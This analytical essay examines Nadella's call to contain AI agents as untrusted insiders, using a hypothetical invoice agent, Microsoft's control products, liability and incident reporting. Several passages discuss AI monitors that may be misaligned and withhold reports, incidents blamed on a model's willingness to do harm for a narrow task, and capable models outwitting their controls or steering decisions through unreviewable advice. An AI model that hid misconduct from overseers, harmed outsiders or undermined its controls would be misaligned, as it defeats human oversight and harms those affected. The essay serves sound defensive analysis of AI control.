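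Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how large that scale can be. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reviewing those at one minute each would have taken 77 people a year of full-time work. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search, also by an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four. Anthropic found those transcripts while gathering material to share with METR.

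Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, which is hard to reconcile with Nadella's rule that no model should verify its own work. Shah and colleagues recognise this danger and say that a safety argument based on supervision must hold even if the monitors are themselves misaligned and choose not to report what they see.

Adversarial tests in 2026 found weaknesses in the AI monitors that developers use on their own agents. Developers have the most access to their models, so if their monitors have weaknesses, a customer has little reason to trust one it can't test. Nadella's warning is therefore well founded, but it isn't a reason for companies to do without monitors. A model might recognise a misleading email to a supplier, which the invoice company can't do with a fixed rule like the one that limits payments to accounts on file.

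The company can count a monitor as reducing its average losses, but not its exposure, which is the most the agent could lose in a day. If a monitor catches nine bad payments in ten, average losses fall by about 90%, but on a given day it might still miss every bad payment.

### Whether alignment can be set aside

Nadella introduces his proposal by "setting aside the hard problem of alignment". He may only mean that companies should "start" on containment without waiting for researchers to solve alignment. But he ends by saying that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people "trust the model the least", which suggests that good enough containment would make alignment matter much less.

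The case for the modest reading is strong. Even a perfectly aligned model can't stop a thief who has its access token, and it may still misread an invoice. If the model is misaligned, the company has little protection besides containment. The company can cap payments without knowing whether its model is aligned.

METR's review of Anthropic's August report suggests that nobody can yet say with confidence which kind of model a company has. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out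 misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review.

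The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities is likely to get weaker with each new model. METR had already relied partly on this argument in October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

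The invoice agent's limits can last longer, because a more capable model still cannot change a supplier's bank details without getting past the check. This is probably the best reason to prefer Nadella's fixed controls wherever a company can write them.

The review also gives customers little assurance about everyday losses, because METR was judging the risk of a catastrophe. A model could send payments meant for a supplier to the wrong account every day without changing that judgement.

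The stronger reading of Nadella's phrase is much harder to defend. The three security incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began with a misconfigured test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to failures of operational security, but also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company had written to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim. A company that had set alignment aside might have stopped at that explanation, fixed the network, and kept a model that was ready to attack strangers the next time a system was left open.

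The more basic objection is that containment fails once a model can outwit the people and software around it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that within a couple of years there may be agents smarter than any living person, with "capabilities we can't effectively constrain". Benton can't prove this forecast. But people design the controls, approve the exceptions and decide when to use the brake, so a system that understood all of this better than they did could exploit their errors.

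Such a model might not have to break out. Suppose the company asks one to redesign its payment rules and gets a 200-page proposal. The finance team can't find anything wrong with it and adopts it. The model only had permission to write a document, the log is complete and the brake works, yet the model has in effect decided who gets paid. Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", but the finance team has little real authority if it can't judge the advice.

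Shah and colleagues don't expect their approach to work against arbitrarily capable systems. They assume that AI will progress without large sudden jumps, so that developers can test their defences on each new generation and correct them. The disagreement is about how soon models will become too capable for the approach, and whether anyone will notice when they do.

Whether containment is adequate depends on the job as well as the model. A person can check an invoice payment against a few records, however clever the agent that proposed it, so containment could work for that job for a long time. It may already be inadequate for an agent whose results nobody at the company understands. A company that only rents models can reasonably leave alignment research to others, but it can't assume that containment will protect it if that research fails.

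### What a company can borrow

The most useful habit a company could take from control research is to state claims that a test could refute. For example, it could claim that even if an attacker chose every request its invoice agent made, no more than $40,000 a day could go to accounts that are new or have changed in the past 30 days. Unlike "our agent is contained", this claim can be tested because it specifies the failure, the limit on the harm and the period. It also makes the gap easy to see, since the limit doesn't cover an attacker who adds or changes an account and waits 31 days before sending money to it.

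The company could write similar claims for its other controls:

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At most $40,000 a day can reach new or recently changed accounts | Testers send requests under the agent's identity, from several copies at once | A higher total in any one day |
| Code on the agent's machine can't reach payroll | Testers run their own code there | Any response from the payroll system |
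| The agent never receives bank details from the supplier file | Testers put an invented account number in the file and search everything the agent reads | The number turns up |
| Any accounts employee can stop new payments within a minute | An unannounced drill | A new payment after the minute is up |

The testers should have a copy of the system with fake money, the full list of rules and plenty of time. Shah and colleagues recommend extra advantages like these for testers who play malicious users, because a real attacker may put in more effort than the testers do. They also recommend separating testers from the people who built the defences, because the builders may overlook the same weaknesses when testing that they overlooked when building.

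If the testers fail to refute the claim, the company has learned only that these testers couldn't do so in the time they had. It should give its auditor the requests the testers tried and the results, not just a pass mark. Cotra's argument for openness applies here on a smaller scale, since an auditor who can see the evidence doesn't have to rely on the testers' judgement.

The company should also repeat the tests on a schedule. METR (2026) prefers periodic assessments of a whole developer to one-off checks of a single model. A company with several agents could likewise assess them together at regular intervals, because two agents that are safe separately may share an inbox or a payment system. Scheduled tests can also catch controls that stop working when no model has changed. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons,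 which Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. A quarterly test of the invoice company's $40,000 cap would catch a similar fault within about three months, provided the test covered it.

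## Who builds the controls, who pays and who answers for failures

Someone has to write the payment rules, keep the logs and run the quarterly tests. A company can give this work to its own staff or buy software that does part of it. Microsoft is one of the main sellers of such software, which is a reason to read its chief executive's advice with some care.

### What Microsoft sells

The central product is Agent 365, which Redmondmag's *Microsoft Agent 365 Goes Live as Company Unveils E7 Suite* (2026) describes as a single place to observe, govern and secure agents, including those from other suppliers. It went on general sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month. Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* also lists it as part of a larger bundle, Microsoft 365 E7, at $99. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, E7 also includes the Copilot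 assistant and Microsoft's main office, security and identity products, and resellers can discount the bundle by 10–15% until the end of December.

If the invoice company has 200 employees and buys a license for each, Agent 365 alone costs $36,000 a year. The bundle costs $237,600, or about $202,000 with the larger discount.

At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since it launched. That is about 250,000 a day, too many for people to have examined each one. When a company connects another supplier's platform, Agent 365 automatically adds that platform's agents to its list. The figure therefore shows how many agents customers can now find, but not how many they have put limits on.

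The most important new feature is probably the extension of Entra Agent ID to agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Each connected agent gets its own identity, which a company can use to apply access rules and to cut the agent off. Microsoft says the extension is in preview and its capabilities vary by platform, and expects to finish the rollout in December. A continuously updated risk rating for each agent is also in preview. It appears in Entra, Defender (which detects attacks) and Purview (which protects and audits data).

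| Principle | Microsoft's nearest product | Price or status | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent controls | Entra Agent ID | Comes with agents connected to Agent 365; preview for other suppliers' agents | Rules for each payment, and a check that applies them |
| Containment | Microsoft Execution Containers, with Entra to withdraw access | Containers on general release; central management partly in preview | A limit on what the agent can lose before anyone reacts |
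| Observe everything | Agent 365 and Purview | $15 per user; Purview charges by use for other companies' AI applications | The exact text the model read, and protection against edits to the log |
| Independent auditability | Purview and Sentinel, a system for collecting security logs | On sale | An auditor outside Microsoft |
| Verifiability | Testing tools in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents | On sale | Tests on a copy of its own payment system |
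| Model diversity | A choice of Claude and OpenAI models in Copilot | On sale | Evidence that the models miss different errors |
| Incident disclosure | None | None | A procedure, and suppliers who have agreed to take part |

No product fully meets any of the seven principles, and the last three rows have the largest gaps. When Microsoft announced the bundle, it used "model diversity" to describe the choice between Claude and OpenAI's models. That choice falls short of what Nadella means by the phrase, because a company that switches from one model to the other still depends on a single model at a time. Microsoft also can't sell access to a model's full reasoning if the model's developer withholds it.

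Some of the controls are themselves AI systems. In *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception* (Holeček, 2026), the head of Microsoft's security business presents a set of security products built around Perception, an agentic system. Perception may be very good at finding attacks, but a buyer should ask which parts of the product are fixed rules and which are models, because only the fixed rules can reliably cap losses.

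### The commercial objection

Microsoft would benefit greatly if companies followed Nadella's advice. Once every model sits behind the same identity system, harness, log and payment check, a company can swap one model for another without changing the rest, so model makers have to compete on price. The supplier of the controls is much harder to replace, because its system holds the company's rules, permissions and years of records. Profit then moves from the model makers to that supplier. Microsoft relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for leading models in Copilot, and Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* discussed whether Microsoft could operate independently of such models.

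Nadella had already made a related argument in his essay "The Reverse Information Paradox", which PPC Land dates to 12 July 2026 and traces to an idea from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's paradox is that a seller of information may have to reveal it to prove that it is worth buying, and the buyer then has no reason to pay. Nadella argued that with AI, the buyer gives knowledge away. ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model without giving up* explains that a customer pays for the model and also teaches its developer through prompts and corrections. If an accounts clerk corrects the invoice agent 50 times, those corrections show how the company handles its suppliers.

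In July, Nadella treated model makers as a threat to their customers' knowledge, and one of his remedies was to keep the orchestration software separate from any one model so that a company could switch models. His October essay recommends the same separation for safety, because he now treats the model itself as a threat to the customer's systems. Microsoft sells the software that both essays advise customers to put between themselves and the model.

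The cost also falls on the customer. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) objects that buyers now carry both the expense and the liability, and speculates that Microsoft will not be the one to build the containment controls. Nadella writes that a model provider's assurances "do not relieve us of that responsibility". A supplier could cite that sentence in a dispute, arguing that a customer who had been told to assume the model was compromised was responsible for failing to contain it.

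A motive doesn't refute an engineering argument, though. *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, a response to the July essay, sensibly suggests asking which parts of the argument still hold when someone else makes it. Most of the October essay does. Anderson, who had no commercial interest in agents, proposed a tamper-proof check for the US Air Force in 1972. Six national cybersecurity agencies recommend separate identities and narrow permissions. Google DeepMind, which would lose money if models became interchangeable, plans to treat its own models as untrusted insiders.

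The objection holds up less well under the same test. Models are far from interchangeable. In Gray Swan's results, the worst model's cheating rate is almost eighty times the best model's, and a company has to repeat its tests after every switch. The most valuable control on the invoice agent is a short set of rules about purchase orders and bank accounts. Microsoft can't supply those rules ready-made, and the accounts department's staff are best placed to write them.

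Part of the objection still holds, because Nadella's principles let the company that sells the model also supply the controls. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* criticised the July essay on similar grounds, because Microsoft had helped to build the trap the essay described. A customer could follow all seven principles with Microsoft products and become more dependent on Microsoft than it was on any model maker.

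### When one supplier provides everything

Suppose the invoice company uses Claude through Microsoft, builds the agent in Foundry, gives it an Entra identity, runs it in a Microsoft container and keeps the logs in Purview. Whether those controls are independent depends on what goes wrong.

Microsoft's controls are independent of a fault in the model. Claude's weights come from Anthropic, and a flaw introduced in training won't change how Entra checks a token. The controls are much less independent of a stolen administrator account, because the thief might be able to change both the agent's permissions and its log settings. They are not independent at all in a dispute with Microsoft, because Microsoft would hold most of the evidence. Its decision not to tell customers about the gap in Copilot's audit log shows that this is a practical problem.

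A 2023 break-in shows how email, identity and logging from one supplier can fail together. Hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and forged access tokens that the identity system accepted as genuine, which let them read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 review, the State Department detected the intrusion from detailed logs that came with a more expensive licence. Organisations with cheaper licences also relied on Microsoft for email, identity and logs, but lacked the log that would have exposed the theft. Microsoft later made more of those logs available at no extra charge.

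Agent 365 also covers agents on other suppliers' platforms. Microsoft now lets companies connect supported platforms without storing passwords for them, by having the other platform trust Entra instead. This removes many credentials that a thief could steal, but a failure in Entra could then affect agents on Google or Salesforce platforms that would otherwise not depend on it.

The invoice company can get some independence without buying every product from a different supplier. It can send the log's latest fingerprint to its auditor every hour and run the payment check on a system that its Microsoft administrators can't change. Many banks will also enforce a daily limit or a list of approved payees for a business customer. If the bank will change the limit only after a phone call to two directors, someone who takes over the company's Microsoft account can't lift it.

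### When the control layer goes down

An outage hit Microsoft 365 in November 2026, in the same week as failures at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, and that Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. ITPro reports that Nadella apologised to customers after a Microsoft 365 outage and promised to keep working on resilience. His essay doesn't discuss what an agent should do when the systems that control it stop working.

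If the controls go down, the invoice agent should stop making payments, as it would in any other stoppage. An agent that answers customers' questions could keep using public information but lose access to customer accounts until the controls are restored. The cooling system's fallback thermostat has to work without the cloud.

Refusing everything when a control fails delays work, and each new control adds to the delay. Suppose a payment needs five services (the harness, the identity system, the payment check, the log and the payment system), and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all five are up 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, the agent is idle for about 10 hours and 600 invoices go out late. If all five run on one cloud and always fail together, the agent is idle for only two hours.

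A single supplier may well mean less downtime, but an outage can leave the company unable to stop an agent that is still running elsewhere. For example, an agent on Google's cloud with an Entra identity may hold a token that works for another hour, while the employee who notices a strange payment can't log in to Agent 365 to stop the agent or open the inbox containing the alert. The company needs a way to stop payments that doesn't depend on a Microsoft login, such as a switch on the payment system or an emergency number at the bank, and should use it in at least one drill.

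The company also has to make sure that nobody bypasses the check, even temporarily, to clear the backlog. The temptation is greatest on the last day of the month, when 480 invoices are waiting. The written procedure should say that employees may pay urgent invoices by hand, under the rules that ordinarily apply to them, and that the agent gets no exemption from the check.

### Building a control layer of one's own

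Some large companies want to own their control layer. iTnews reports that the Australian bank ANZ has set up an "enterprise AI control plane" for centralised governance and control.

ANZ's other projects suggest why a bank might want one. In February, ANZ (2026) announced that it was deploying Salesforce's Agentforce in the system its business bankers use to manage customers. iTnews' *ANZ 'redefines' institutional data service with Gemini AI* describes a service with four agents on Google's cloud, and Capital Brief's *ANZ prepares agentic AI platform to boost institutional banking* describes a multi-agent chatbot that the bank developed with Amazon. Salesforce's console would show only some of these agents. Australian banks also have less freedom than most companies to leave the matter to suppliers, because Australia's prudential standard CPS 230 requires them to manage risks from their service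 providers and to keep critical operations running through severe disruption.

A bank that builds its own control layer can write one set of rules and keep them when it changes supplier. But it can enforce those rules only where an agent's actions pass through the bank's systems. For example, the bank's software can stop a Salesforce agent from changing a customer record held in Salesforce only if Salesforce provides a way to do so. The bank also has to repair its connections whenever a supplier changes its product, and flaws in the bank's software may go unnoticed for longer because nobody else uses that software.

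The term "control plane" can also describe a tool for monitoring AI. Telstra, a telecoms company, uses it for a tool that provides "real-time visibility of AI performance, risk and cost", according to iTnews' *Telstra's new control tool to deliver more "disciplined" AI*. Telstra had identified 380 uses for AI and worried that software and cloud bills would cancel out the savings. It declined to explain how the tool works. A tool that only displays what agents do would have shown the invoice agent's bad payments without stopping any of them, so a company buying or building a control plane needs to know whether it can block an action.

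The invoice company is too small to build all these controls itself. It can buy identity, isolation and log storage, which are much the same for every customer, and either build the check on payments itself or have its accounting supplier build it.

### Who answers for a loss

At least three companies may have contributed to a bad payment: the model's developer, the platform's seller and the company that deployed the agent. The deployer is usually the first to answer to outsiders. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Similarly, if the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the real supplier will still expect the deployer to pay.

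The deployer can then try to recover the loss from its suppliers, but its contracts will probably limit the amount. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. For 200 users of Agent 365, that cap would be $36,000. The invoice agent can lose more than that in one day, even if its $40,000 limit on payments to new and changed accounts works properly.

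It seems fairest for each company to answer for the part it controls, but that rule is hard to apply. Suppose an employee cancels the agent's token at 10:13 and a thief keeps using it until 11:13. The delay comes from the platform, but Microsoft documents it, so the customer knew or could have known about it and chose not to add another limit. The customer is therefore partly responsible for this weakness, as for any other that a supplier documents.

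If a model has been tampered with, the developer should clearly answer for it. But the customer has to prove the tampering, which is hard because the training records and weights are on the developer's servers.

A company can improve its position before it signs a contract by asking for notice of changes to the model, the harness and the permission software, a deadline for the supplier to report flaws in its logs, and a promise to preserve evidence after an incident. A higher liability cap for failures of the supplier's own controls would be worth more than any of these, but a customer with 200 users may not have the bargaining power to get one.

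Courts may shift some of the burden. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case concerns a developer's own tests, so a ruling would not settle who pays when a customer's agent goes wrong. But foreseeability also matters in ordinary negligence claims. A company that lets an agent pay out unlimited sums will find it hard to call the loss unforeseeable after Nadella told everyone in his essay to expect it, and a claimant could quote that essay against Microsoft as well.

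The EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product, apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, so they won't help the invoice company.

The EU's AI Act divides duties in advance, but only for "high-risk" uses such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, not for paying invoices. The provider of a high-risk system must build in automatic logging and "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets people halt the system in a safe state. The deployer must appoint people with the competence and authority to oversee the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so Purview's 180-day retention of logs from other companies' AI applications would fall just short if Purview held the only copy.

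A company that builds its own hiring agent on a rented model may count as both provider and deployer, with the duties of each. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Telling other people what went wrong

Nadella wants the people affected by a failure to hear about it promptly, and the whole industry to learn what went wrong, which controls failed and how to prevent a repeat. He adds that disclosure should include "implementation details that change the behavior of agents at runtime", by which he presumably means things like hidden instructions, harness settings and automatic switches from one model to another. This is one of the most demanding requests in the essay because suppliers tend to guard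 these details closely. Microsoft could begin to meet it without waiting for anyone else.

Current law asks for much less:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | The state's emergency office within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
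| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (once those rules apply) | Providers; deployers must alert them | Serious incidents, such as death or serious damage to property | National authorities, normally within 15 days |
| EU data protection law | The company responsible for the data | Breaches of personal data | The regulator within 72 hours where there is a risk to people, and the people themselves if the risk is high |

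Only the last of these can require a company to tell the people affected. If the invoice agent sends $4,800 to a fraudster instead of a packaging company, probably none of the four applies. Even the Hugging Face break-in may not fall under SB 53. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in meets each of these conditions.

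The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, adds some outside scrutiny. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft is not among the six. An auditor could check whether a developer's account of an incident is complete, which customers can't do. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and customers benefit only if they can see the findings.

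Aviation has had a better system for fifty years. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

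An AI version would need a similar body that neither sells AI nor fines the companies that report to it, and it would need to offer those companies something in return for reporting. Pilots get protection from penalties, and they have a strong personal interest in learning from other pilots' mistakes. A company that reports a flaw in its agents risks lawsuits and lost customers, while its competitors benefit. Some legal protection for the report itself might help, as long as anyone who has suffered a loss can still get the underlying records. Companies could learn from the reports that a failure is possible before it happens to them, but not how common it is, because people choose what to report.

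Confidential reports can't do the first job Nadella describes, because a report without names doesn't help the supplier whose money went missing, so the invoice company needs a separate rule. It could promise to phone any supplier within one working day of discovering that the agent had misdirected a payment or exposed the supplier's bank details, even if no law required the call and no one had yet worked out which company was to blame.
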